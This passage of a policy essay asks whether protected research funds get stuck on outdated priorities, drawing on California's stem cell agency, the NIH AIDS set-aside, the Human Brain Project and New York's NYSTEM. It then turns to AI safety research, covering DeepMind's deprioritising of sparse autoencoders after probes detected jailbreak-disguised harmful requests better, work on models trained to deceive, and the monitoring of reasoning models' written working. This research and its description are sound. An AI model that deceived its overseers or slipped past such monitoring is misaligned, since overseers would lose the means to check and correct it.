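| Early translational, October 2010 | 19 ($67 million) | 5 ($18 million) | 12 ($42 million) |
| Early translational, May 2012 | 21 ($69 million) | 6 ($19 million) | 15 ($50 million) |

Some rows do not add up because a few projects fell into other categories, such as cancer stem cells. "Translational" research is work meant to turn laboratory findings into treatments.

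Lozier's figures hold up well when checked against other sources, which was necessary because Lozier had a motive to show that embryonic research was losing. CIRM's *$24 Million in New Stem Cell Research Funding Awarded* (2008) confirms the 16 cell-line grants. Judging by the project titles in CIRM's *New Cell Lines*, the agency's page for that round, eight of them dealt only with reprogrammed adult cells, and the final sums for those eight total $11.6 million. For the disease teams, California Healthline's *California’s Stem Cell Agency Awards $230M for 14 Research Grants*, citing the New York Times, also reports that four of the 14 projects were embryonic.

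Aaron Levine, a Georgia Tech scholar without Lozier's commitments, built a database of state stem cell grants and found that 75% of California's grants up to December 2009 supported embryonic work, according to Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2010). This is roughly consistent with Lozier's data for rounds to the end of 2009, in which about 82% of the grants involved embryonic cells or cloning. Those grants received only about 55% of the money, because the early embryonic grants were small and the disease-team grants were fewer and larger. The agency's newer and bigger commitments had already moved away from embryonic cells, a shift that is hard to see from the number of grants alone.

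Only one of the 14 disease-team projects, a Stanford project on a blistering skin disease, has reprogrammed cells in its title. Most of the other non-embryonic projects used adult stem cells or targeted the stem cells that may drive cancers. Reprogrammed cells, the new technology that had supposedly made embryos unnecessary, therefore played only a small part in the round that newspapers treated as California's turn away from embryos.

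Reprogrammed cells later took over one field. In March 2013 CIRM awarded $32 million to nine projects on reprogrammed cells and nothing to embryonic ones, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *New California Grants Once Again Bolster Ethical Stem Cell Alternatives*. Half the money was for creating 9,000 cell lines for studying disease, and $10 million was for a bank to store and distribute lines. A later review, *Human iPSC banking*, gives the number of lines CIRM had generated as 1,556.

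### How reprogrammed cells got past the priority rule

Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells are ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, that scientists have reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic stem cells. Researchers in Japan made them from mouse cells in 2006, and scientists reported human ones in November 2007. Within weeks, CIRM responded with a call for new cell lines that explicitly invited work on iPS cells. Application forms were available by 17 December 2007, and the deadline was 5 February 2008.

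By mid-January 2008, CIRM had committed almost $260 million in research grants, less than 9% of its $3 billion (CIRM, 2008). The yearly ceilings, and the lawsuits that supporters had resented, had kept most of the fund uncommitted until the important discovery was made. In the terms of the option-value model, CIRM had waited and learned, although nobody had planned it.

The call offered awards in two categories, one for new lines from surplus embryos and one for lines from other sources, including cloning and iPS cells. Before any applications arrived, CIRM planned up to eight awards in each category, which set the even split that Lozier reported. The split is therefore not evidence of whether reviewers preferred one method to the other. When 57 letters of intent came in, CIRM's new president, Alan Trounson, was pleased to find a good balance between the two categories.

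iPS research plainly met the first half of the legal test's definition of pluripotency. The call defined pluripotent cells purely by their ability to produce all three of the basic tissue layers from which a body develops, so cells from any source could qualify.

The federal test was harder to meet. iPS cells do not come from embryos, so Bush's limits did not apply to them and the NIH could fund work on them. The call applied the test loosely, promising "particular consideration" for work that federal programmes could not fund and asking applicants to explain this "if applicable". Stanford Medicine's *researchers get stem cell institute grants for 5 6 million* (2008) reports that reviewers gave special consideration to research unlikely to get federal money, which made the test a preference, not a requirement. The statute also left room for this, since almost any scientist with a new method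 can claim that federal money will be neither timely nor sufficient. The call did not mention the two-thirds exception.

CIRM seems to have applied the federal test just as loosely to embryonic research. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* examined 185 embryonic cell studies that CIRM helped fund, published from 2008 to 2011. Of these, 171 (92.4%) used lines that had been eligible for federal money under Bush, and 143 used no others. Even among the 75 studies without NIH grants, two-thirds used only those lines. Looking at six states together, Levine judged that only a fairly small portion of the research was clearly ineligible for federal funding. He suggested that scientists have many incentives to stay with existing lines. One is probably that using the same cells as other laboratories lets them compare their results with more published work.

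This makes CIRM's flexibility look a little less impressive. Its staff did not have to break a rigid rule to fund iPS cells, because they had never enforced the rigid part. Outsiders could also learn very little from the wording of the priority rule about what the fund would support.

### The complaint that California was stuck

In his State of the Union address of January 2008, President Bush presented reprogramming as a chance to move past the argument over embryos. Opponents of embryo research took the discovery to mean that California had committed billions to an approach that scientists were leaving behind. Tarne made this case for Lozier, recalling that in 1999 a national bioethics commission had considered it justifiable to take stem cells from leftover embryos only if no less morally problematic alternative existed. He argued that CIRM's grants now showed that such alternatives did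 exist. By 2013 he was calling embryonic research "old and dated".

Yet the press comment that Tarne collected is hard to reconcile with a charge of lock-in. After the disease-team awards of October 2009, the San Diego Union-Tribune found it ironic that many of the projects CIRM now funded did not use the cells that had led to its creation. The New York Times saw the awards as a tacit admission that the promise of embryonic cells was still far off. Critics cannot easily accuse a fund of being stuck with embryonic cells and of having abandoned them at once, and the grant record fits abandonment better.

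Tarne also infers too much from the funding rounds he chose. CIRM wanted the disease teams to have a product ready for human trials within four years. This gave adult stem cells a large advantage, because doctors had been attempting bone marrow transplants since the late 1950s. A shift toward adult cells shows that they were closer to clinical use in 2009, but not that embryonic cells would be less useful later.

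Two other changes could explain the shift. President Obama lifted Bush's limits in March 2009, and by August 2012 the NIH had approved 178 embryonic lines for federal funding. Under the priority rule, this weakened the claim of ordinary work with those lines on California's money, though federal money still could not pay for deriving new ones. Trounson, who had become the agency's president in January 2008, wanted a "pipeline to cures", so the agency's revised strategy put more money into projects near clinical trials. The grant record cannot separate the effects of science, politics and the agency's new president, since all three pushed the same way within about two years.

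The Institute of Medicine committee, which reported at the end of 2012, found that CIRM's programmes "have been responsive to scientific advances occurring outside of California". This is the closest there is to an independent assessment of lock-in, but the committee was not asked to rigorously evaluate CIRM's scientific contributions or particular grants. As an example of the agency's links with outside research, it cited partnerships with funders in Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, rather than a change in the topics CIRM funded. The grant record is better evidence, and it supports the committee's finding.

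CIRM could also stop projects. In 2011, about 18 months after the disease teams started work, panels of advisers met each team to judge its progress. CIRM let 12 of the 14 projects continue unchanged, revised the goals of a heart project at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, and ended a brain tumour project at the University of California, San Francisco, that had missed its milestones.

### What stayed where it was

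The board's structure changed little. In 2009 the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state watchdog, recommended significant changes to CIRM's governance, and CIRM adopted only a few. The Institute of Medicine committee then objected that board members had influence over grants at every stage, although some had an interest in particular diseases and others represented institutions that stood to gain. Rejected applicants could also petition the board directly. By October 2012 the board had heard 62 petitions and funded 20 of the applications, and it had sometimes moved an application from the lowest of three tiers to the highest.

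The committee wanted the board to stop deciding on individual applications, and noted that CIRM might need the legislature's help to do this fully. In March 2013 the board considered changes to its bylaws in response, according to the agenda in CIRM (2013). The same agenda included the iPS awards, so the board could evidently change its research programme and its bylaws at one meeting, though it could not change its own list of seats.

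It is less clear that the advocates' seats on the board locked in any research priorities. Ten of the 14 disease-team awards in 2009 went to conditions that had an advocate on the board, half of them cancers. The other four went to stroke, sickle cell disease, macular degeneration and a blistering skin disease, none of which had a seat. Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal cord injury had seats but won no awards in that round.

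The laboratories CIRM paid for also outlasted the reason for them. CIRM funded them because people feared that federal law would keep stem cell research out of any facility built with federal money. It committed $271 million to major facilities in 2008, and Obama changed the federal policy the following year. Probably little of that money was wasted, because a cell biology laboratory can house many kinds of cell research, which means the buildings were not very "dedicated" in the OECD's sense.

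The restriction to stem cell research probably mattered more. Californians had voted for cures, and a conventional drug might cure a disease more cheaply than any cell transplant, but CIRM could fund work outside its stem cell categories only through the two-thirds exception. Scientists and staff responded by interpreting "stem cell research" broadly. The Institute of Medicine committee remarked that several disease teams did not fit neatly into what people generally consider stem cell research and were extensions of more conventional treatments. One Stanford team was developing antibodies against leukaemia stem cells. The committee did not criticise these projects and attributed the mismatch to the youth of the field. Levine raised the possibility that some scientists related their work to stem cells only to be eligible for state money, but said that nobody yet knew. Any real lock-in at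 CIRM was most likely in good proposals that never reached the agency because they had nothing to do with stem cells, and neither Lozier's counts nor the committee's review could detect those.

### The pressure to show cures

CIRM's limited term affected its choices at least as much as its founding priority did. The campaign had promised cures, but the money would run out after roughly ten years of grants. The agency admitted in its 2006 strategic plan that it was unlikely to develop a treatment for routine use in that time. It aimed to show in patients that cells grown from pluripotent cells could restore function for at least one disease.

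The goals grew as the deadline approached. The 2012 plan called for ten therapies in early clinical trials, covering at least five areas of medicine. To reach that target, CIRM planned to spend about $500 million of its uncommitted money on developing treatments, compared with $227 million in its first six years. Training, which had received $296 million in those years, would now get $60 million or nothing. The Institute of Medicine committee understood the pressure to show progress "within its limited time frame" but called the goals unrealistic, because new treatments take a long time to develop and early trials often fail. It noted that bone marrow transplants between people who were not identical twins took more than 20 years of studies in patients before doctors established that they worked.

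The agency's largest commitment to an embryonic treatment shows the risk. In 2011 CIRM agreed to lend $25 million to Geron, which was testing cells derived from embryonic stem cells in people with spinal cord injuries. Geron stopped the trial, citing its finances, just over a year after treating the first patient. It repaid the $6.4 million it had drawn, with interest.

CIRM's history complicates the idea that a fixed term protects a fund from lock-in. The agency moved away from its founding priority, but partly because it needed results before the money ended. A permanent fund with the same priority could have waited longer for embryonic cells to produce results, which may or may not have been better.

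### Proposition 14

In November 2020 CIRM's supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14. The original reason for a state programme had mostly gone, since the federal government had been funding work on embryonic cells for more than a decade. CalMatters (2020) reported that some scientists argued the field no longer needed taxpayers' help. The pandemic had also damaged the state's economy. The measure passed with 51% of the vote after supporters spent nearly $21 million. With interest, it will cost about $7.8 billion.

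The new measure widened CIRM's scope by naming genetics, personalised medicine and ageing as possible vital research opportunities. It also gave the agency a task that the founders had neglected, making the resulting treatments affordable. California Stem Cell Report (2020) put that effort at $155 million. In other respects the drafters followed the approach of 2004. They reserved $1.5 billion for diseases of the brain and nervous system. According to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*, they enlarged the board from 29 seats to 35 and set aside at least 0.5% of the money for shared laboratories dedicated to embryonic stem cell research. That is only about $27 million, but it meant that embryonic stem cell research still had protected funding sixteen years after the first vote.

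A second public vote therefore did not guarantee that priorities would be reconsidered. The people who had benefited from the old measure had the most reason to write the new one, and voters could only accept or reject it as a whole.

### Was the founding priority obsolete?

Even if embryonic research became outdated the day scientists reported human iPS cells, little of CIRM's money was at stake. The $121 million of early 2007 came before the discovery. The later rounds in Lozier's table gave embryonic projects about $170 million up to May 2012. Research on the immune rejection of transplanted cells, which Tarne also considered mainly embryonic, received another $25 million, and a few smaller programmes had a mix of cell types. Embryonic research therefore received perhaps $200 million after the discovery, out of more than $1.3 billion that CIRM had awarded in total.

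CIRM also had a reason to keep funding embryonic work. Scientists made the first iPS cells by using viruses to insert genes, and the agency noted in its 2007 call that embryos were then the only source of human pluripotent cells without genetic modification. In CIRM's 2008 announcement of the applications, Trounson said the new methods were promising but still "in their infancy" as a route to treatments. The agency had the power to switch, considered the alternative, and explained its decision to fund both. By the test in the previous section, that is deliberate persistence rather than lock-in.

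Clinical results from 2025 suggest that the persistence was reasonable. Vertex Pharmaceuticals tested insulin-producing cells, grown from an embryonic line, in people with type 1 diabetes. A year after treatment, ten of the 12 people who received a full dose no longer needed insulin injections, though they had to take drugs to suppress their immune systems. For Parkinson's disease, BlueRock Therapeutics gave 12 patients nerve cells from an embryonic line, and doctors at Kyoto University gave seven patients nerve cells from an iPS line. Both teams reported that the transplants appeared safe and that brain scans suggested the cells had survived. The Kyoto team assessed movement in six patients, and four improved when tested off their usual medication. These were small trials without control groups, so they cannot show which cell source is better, but they largely refute the claim that embryonic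 cells had become a dead end by 2008.

California deserves only limited credit for Vertex's successful diabetes trial. Vertex bought ViaCyte, the diabetes company among CIRM's 2009 disease teams, but the cells in the trial came from Semma Therapeutics. For some purposes, iPS cells were also better than embryonic stem cells. A researcher who wants to study how Huntington's disease develops can take skin from a patient and grow cells that carry the same mutation, which is much harder to arrange with donated embryos. From 2013, CIRM's money for that kind of work went almost entirely to iPS cells.

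CIRM took up a rival method within weeks, which shows that an insulated fund can do so. Because embryonic research never plainly failed, we can't tell from this case whether such a fund can give up a priority that has.

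## Whether insulation is what keeps old priorities in place

California's record alone cannot show whether insulation makes a fund slower to change its priorities, because nobody knows how the same agency would have behaved on yearly budgets. Other funders offer a rough comparison. If insulation were the main cause of priority lock-in, funders on annual appropriations should change priorities fairly easily, and protected funders should change them more slowly.

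### AIDS research at the NIH

Congress votes on the NIH's money every year, so the agency has almost none of the insulation that critics blame for priority lock-in. It nevertheless spent about 10% of its budget on HIV/AIDS for roughly 25 years, while the epidemic, the treatments and the budget changed a great deal.

The share grew out of an emergency. In 1986 Congress began earmarking money for AIDS, telling the NIH's institutes to spend part of their regular appropriations on the disease. AIDS funding then grew by between 81% and 111% a year through fiscal year 1988, and by about 25% in each of the next two years, according to the National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). By 1990 it had added $741 million to the NIH's budget, just under 10% of the $7.6 billion total.

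*Less funding for AIDS*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, dates the 10% set-aside to an agreement between the NIH and Congress in the early 1990s, when most patients lived for less than a year after diagnosis. The agreed figure was therefore close to the level that spending had already reached during the emergency. By 2015 the NIH was spending $3 billion a year on AIDS, about four times the 1990 figure, and its total budget had also grown about fourfold. If officials had weighed AIDS against other diseases afresh each year, AIDS spending and the total budget would probably not have grown at such similar rates.

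The legal standing of the 10% was vague. Treatment Action Group's *Countering threats to AIDS research at NIH*, an appeal by an AIDS advocacy organisation, attributes the figure to language that Congress put in the annual budget. But COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014), a bulletin from an association of social science societies, reports that the director of the NIH's AIDS office said that year that the allocation did not follow a formula. Both accounts could be right, since no formula was needed if the agency and Congress each expected the other to want about 10%.

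Critics argued that AIDS placed a fairly small burden on American society but could get a larger share of NIH funding than heart disease, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015), which summarises a feature in the journal Science. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, told a member of Congress that the agency was ready to abandon the AIDS set-aside.

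Minutes of NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2015), a gathering of the agency's outside advisers, record the view that AIDS remained a priority because 50,000 Americans had caught HIV every year for 20 years and a vaccine or cure now looked possible. The need may have been less constant. A later budget document from the NIH Office of AIDS Research reported that new diagnoses fell by 19% between 2005 and 2014, and suggested that NIH-funded prevention research may have been the cause. If so, the decline is a poor argument for having spent less on the research, though it may be a good argument for spending less in future.

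In November 2015 Treatment Action Group (2015) wrote to the senators in charge of the NIH's budget to dispute what Senator Bill Cassidy had said about AIDS spending at a hearing. The group warned that his errors could "undermine the prioritization process under way at the Office of AIDS Research". So the advocates were defending a review of priorities as well as funding.

That review had begun when Collins asked a group of outside experts to name the most important AIDS research for the next three to five years. The group reported in May 2014, and in August 2015 the NIH adopted four priorities:

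- reducing new infections, including through vaccines
- developing safer and simpler treatments
- research toward a cure
- preventing and treating the other illnesses that come with HIV

Staff then began sorting AIDS-funded projects into high, medium and low priority. Projects that did not focus directly on HIV counted as low priority and would lose their AIDS money when they next competed for renewal. The money would go into a common pool for high-priority AIDS projects at any of the institutes. The first round covered only grants due for renewal in fiscal year 2016, and the NIH planned similar rounds for several years. Some of the protected money had apparently been paying for work only loosely connected to HIV, which is predictable when one label has a guaranteed share of funding.

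In December 2015 Congress passed a budget without the 10% language. Treatment Action Group called this a "potentially massive" threat to the science, but very little money left AIDS research. KFF's *NIH AIDS Research Budget To Remain About $3B In FY16* reported that spending would stay level. The Office of AIDS Research reported totals of $3.000 billion for 2016 and $2.994 billion for 2017, a fall of less than $6 million.

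The NIH's whole budget rose by 6.6% in 2016, to $32.2 billion, according to NIAID (2016), the NIH institute that handles infectious diseases. AIDS research slipped to about 9.3% of the total. A full 10% would have been about $220 million more, which is a fair estimate of how much money ending the convention moved to other diseases in the first year.

Priorities changed more within the AIDS budget. Work on a cure had no budget of its own until a few years before fiscal year 2017, when the Office of AIDS Research allocated it 6%, according to NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Office of AIDS Research Advisory Council Forty-Third Meeting* (2016). That was about $180 million a year if the percentage applied to the full $3 billion. Part of the increase must have come while the 10% convention still held, so the convention did not stop the office from responding to scientific developments in its own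 field.

The 10% share fits the definition of priority lock-in fairly well, because the NIH's purpose is better health and the share seems to have lasted more through habit than through repeated comparison with other diseases. Critics of durable funding could reply that the case supports their side, since the earmark was itself a kind of protection and did spare AIDS research from competing with other diseases. However, elected officials created the earmark and could have removed it in any of about 25 annual budgets. The case is therefore evidence against fixing a topic's share of the money, whoever fixes it, but not against keeping politicians away from the money.

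### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was closer to what critics of insulation have in mind. The European Union launched it in October 2013 as a ten-year "flagship", with up to €1 billion expected from the EU and national governments. According to Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, it involved 112 institutions and aimed to build a computer model of the brain, down to individual cells, within the decade. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, came up with the idea and helped to run the project.

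The dispute began in May 2014, when it became clear that the Human Brain Project's leaders planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the next phase. In July neuroscientists published an open letter that attacked the project's science and management and threatened a boycott. More than 800 scientists signed it, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reported that the signatories thought dropping cognitive neuroscience turned an interdisciplinary project into a computer science project.

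According to a presentation by the Human Brain Project (2015), the project's board of directors, which had a new president, started mediation in October 2014 under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Scientific American instead credits Markram with starting it, and Research Professional News credits the European Commission. All but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. In its report, published in March 2015, the committee objected to the concentration of power in a few scientists, above all Markram. It asked the directors to break the planned simulation into smaller and better-defined parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

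On 26 February 2015, before the full report was published, the Human Brain Project's board voted to disband the three-person executive committee (*Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, Physics Today, 2015). Later that year the project brought cognitive neuroscience back into its core programme, planned new bodies for independent oversight and began making the selection of research partners more competitive.

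The ten-year commitment protected the project's founding vision better than its funding. The EU kept the project and its ten-year term, and the project kept its emphasis on computing and simulation. It cost about €600 million, less than planned. This was partly foreseeable, since the mediators had already warned of reduced EU funding and of national agencies' reluctance to become partners. The project closed in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, but it left a set of shared digital tools for brain research.

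The main problem was how the leaders used their freedom to alter the programme, not rules that nobody could change. The change that caused the revolt was their choice, and it brought the project closer to the founder's idea at the expense of a field that might have corrected it. A fund can therefore keep its founding priority because the founder runs it, even when its rules allow change. Undoing this required a public revolt but no new law, and took about eight months from the open letter to the mediators' report. The project's own presentation described the European Commission's review of its first year as positive, which suggests that the reviewers missed the problems hundreds of neuroscientists saw, or did not consider them urgent.

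The United States started its own large brain research programme, the BRAIN Initiative, in the same year. Scientific American considered its decisions far more competitive and open than the European ones, while conceding that peer review tends to favour established ideas. The American programme was funded by annual appropriations, but it also spread its money over many teams and had no single scientific vision to defend. Either of these other differences could explain the greater competition and openness on its own.

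### Stem cell research in New York and other states

New York's stem cell programme, NYSTEM, is the closest example of a programme like California's without the insulation. It began in 2007 and depended on the state's yearly budget. Politicians also had strong influence over the people who ran it. According to New York State's *Funding Committee* (2021), the governor appointed 12 of the 13 members of the committee that oversaw the money, half of them on the nomination of legislative leaders. The remaining member was the state's health commissioner.

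NYSTEM reports issuing 24 calls for applications and making 372 awards, worth $396 million, to 37 institutions. *In blow to health care's innovation economy, state cancels funding* (Kaufman, 2021) estimated the total at $490 million, and Crain's New York's *Stem cell research hits inflection point* (2022) called NYSTEM a $600 million programme, a figure that may include money the state planned to spend but never awarded. NYSTEM's totals do not break down awards by cell type, so they cannot show whether New York turned to iPS cells sooner than California did. In any case, New York had less embryonic work to turn away from, because it had no early round devoted entirely to such work.

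In April 2021 the state budget stopped new funding for the programme and set it to close in 2025, when the last contracts would expire. NYSTEM had already invited applications for another $50 million, enough for about 70 awards, but it never made those awards. Five months earlier, Californians had voted to renew their own agency's funding.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that New York stopped funding stem cell research because the science had moved on. The decision came 14 years after the discovery of human iPS cells and ended funding for every kind of stem cell research, old and new. The state did not move the money to a better line of work with the same purpose. Emmanuelle Passegué, the director of Columbia University's stem cell initiative, had moved to New York from the University of California. In *Written testimony in support of the New York State Stem Cell Science* programme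 (2021), she told legislators that closing it would make it harder to recruit scientists and find new treatments.

A year later, Crain's New York found that researchers who had relied on the programme had run out of money and stopped work, in some cases just as treatments became ready for clinical trials. These accounts come from people who wanted the funding restored. AMSNY (2022), an association of the state's 17 medical schools, was campaigning to return the programme to its earlier budget of $44.8 million a year. But the abandoned $50 million round is documented, and it is a large loss for a programme of that size.

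The yearly budget made the programme easy to end, but not easy to restart. The legislature had also left behind language that prevented any new grants, which AMSNY asked it to remove, so supporters needed a change in the law as well as money in the budget. Within two months of the cut, one member introduced New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7984* (2021) to continue the programme's board, and legislators introduced a bill with the same aim in the 2025–26 session.

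Programmes that depend on yearly budgets do not always end this way. Maryland has paid for stem cell grants from its annual budget since 2007 and has kept its programme going. Connecticut took a middle course in 2005, when it promised $100 million over ten years. New Jersey's voters refused in 2007 to borrow $450 million for stem cell research. New York's decision therefore owed something to its own politics and finances, and is not the normal outcome for an unprotected fund. It does show that the choice may be between a rigid fund and none, although arguments about lock-in usually compare a rigid fund with a flexible one.

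### Scientists are slow to change topic

A fund can change its stated priorities quickly, but it still needs scientists who will do the new work. The best evidence on how willing they are comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), in which the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for particular topics. The NIH makes these offers through requests for applications, which describe the research it wants and set aside funds for it.

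Myers used NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009 to study which scientists applied when the NIH requested research on a topic. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier work matched a request by comparing the terms in their published abstracts with those in the request, as ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains. Scientists who apply for money on an unfamiliar topic give up some of the advantage of their existing skills and equipment, and have to judge how many better-placed rivals will also apply. Myers fitted a model of that choice to the data to express the cost of moving to a new topic as a sum of money.

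The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of moving a scientist by one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. It called that distance "a qualitatively small difference". The published paper's abstract omits the figures and says that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of money. A chart from the paper, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows that similarity to a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply much more than the size of the budget did.

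Suppose the board of the invented Guaranteed Fund from earlier, which has $50 million a year, wants ten of its laboratories to move by one standard deviation. At Myers's price, this would cost an extra $10 million a year, a fifth of the budget. The board could save most of that money by letting old grants expire and funding other people who already work on the new topic, but in a young field there may not be enough of them.

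Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and concluded that this may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting. The evidence shows that steering research is expensive and slow, not that funders should avoid it. A funder with no insulation would face the same expense.

Myers's figures may not apply to every field, because he studied biomedical scientists, whose skills, animals and equipment often suit one kind of experiment. Changing topics may cost much less where researchers need mainly computers. He also inferred the cost from scientists' choices about applying for funding, since nobody assigned topics at random. His measure depends on vocabulary, and two projects can use the same method but different words.

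His results do help explain why California could move so quickly. Growing iPS cells takes much the same skills as growing embryonic ones, so a laboratory that worked on one could easily take up the other. The same board might have found it much harder to persuade its grantees to work on conventional drugs.

Funders seldom pay for a scientist's move to a new topic. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a blog post on his findings, Myers (2019) wrote that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let a scientist change the focus of a laboratory. Funders expect the money to produce research from the start, which favours people who already know the topic.

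Longer grants might even make scientists more adventurous. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of American academic researchers a hypothetical grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would affect their plans. Longer grants made only tenured professors, who already had secure jobs, more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed. The grants were hypothetical, and taking a risk is not the same as changing topic, but the result is some evidence against the claim that long commitments make research rigid, at least for people with secure jobs.

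### How much of the freezing comes from insulation

These cases give little support to the prediction that unprotected funders change course more readily. Congress voted on the NIH's budget every year, yet one share of it stayed steady for about 25 years. California's agency, which was far better protected, funded work on iPS cells within months of their discovery. The Human Brain Project had a long commitment and stuck to its founder's idea, but this was because of who controlled it. A different board could have acted sooner under the same rules.

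Insulation probably matters more once people agree that a priority should go. Congress ended the AIDS share by leaving some words out of a budget, whereas California could lift its fund's restriction to stem cell research only through another statewide vote. On this evidence, habits, grantees, founders and the cost of changing topic account for most of the lock-in, and insulation makes some of it last longer. An insulated fund may follow its field late, as the critics argue, but so may a fund without insulation.

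This conclusion rests on four main cases, all of which funded biomedical research: one American agency, one European project and two state programmes. They differ in size, purpose and country as well as in insulation, so comparing any two of them cannot isolate its effect. People also wrote about these cases because something dramatic happened, and a fund that quietly adjusted its priorities every few years, or failed to, would have attracted less attention. The comparison also lacks the case that would help critics most, a protected fund whose founding method had plainly failed and whose board wanted to abandon it but had no legal power to do so. Such funds may well exist, and if several were found, the estimate of how much insulation contributes to lock-in would have to rise.

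## How fast priorities change in AI safety research

The case against durable funding for AI safety research depends on how quickly the field's best priorities change. A priority can go out of date because a method works less well than hoped, because the AI systems under study change, or because AI starts doing work that grants used to pay people to do.

### Turnover in the yearly surveys

The best public record of what AI safety researchers work on is a survey that a small group has published every year since 2023. It lists "agendas", which are lines of work that share methods, aims or leaders and may span several organisations. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, has 55 entries. One of its compilers wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he joined the field.

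The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), has about 60 entries. Judging by their descriptions, roughly 44 of the 55 agendas from 2023 reappear, a few of them merged with others. Of the 11 that dropped out, nine have no entry of their own, one is on a list of inactive agendas, and one is on a list of agendas with no public output that year. The compilers had estimated staff numbers for seven of the 11, and six of those seven had four people or fewer.

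That is a loss of one agenda in five in a year. At a constant rate, about a third of the original list would remain after five years and about a tenth after ten, which is close to the compiler's impression. The real rate is probably slower, because small projects disappear first and the larger ones should last longer. A project can also leave the list without ending. The 2024 compilers at first left out Steve Byrnes's work on the brain's social instincts, then restored it after he pointed out that he was still doing it.

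Research agendas can also keep their names while the work changes. The 2024 compilers wrote that shard theory, which models an AI system as a collection of competing influences, had become more of an experimental programme. They folded a 2023 agenda called Open Agency Architecture into a wider effort to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. That effort includes ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has since changed direction.

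The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers about 70 agendas, but it is hard to compare with the others. The compilers redrew their categories, and the *Methodology* page on the survey's website describes the new ones as specific to that year. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the compilers searched harder. They estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year. The 2025 edition is therefore evidence of growth, but not of how many agendas ended.

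### When a method disappoints: sparse autoencoders

One of the new entries in 2024 was for sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to an idea that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

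x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the model's list of numbers, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises every f that is not zero, so only a few are active at once. Researchers hoped each direction would match one readable concept and that they could use these concepts to find deception inside a model. At the end of 2024, the survey's compilers estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on the method full time.

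In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They chose to test it on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", wordings that trick a model into complying.

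The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to draw one dividing line through the model's raw activations. They used 4,046 training examples, then tested both on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the autoencoder to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

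The opposite happened. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information that helps detect harmful requests, because when the team ran a probe on its reconstruction instead of the original numbers, the score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the extra training.

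The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders because they had helped the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and correcting this flaw probably improved the probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results on different tasks, and the combined evidence persuaded them. Later work has mostly supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

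If a law had made sparse autoencoders a fund's priority in late 2024, that priority would have been outdated within months. The broader priority of interpretability would still have been current, because DeepMind's team stayed in that field and moved to other questions, such as how models trained to deceive work inside. By the end of 2025, the survey included an agenda for people who had made a similar choice. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes it as using lightweight tools, such as probes, on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

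### When the systems change: reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, arrived in September 2024. They gave safety researchers a new opportunity, because a person or another AI system can check the working for signs of bad intent.

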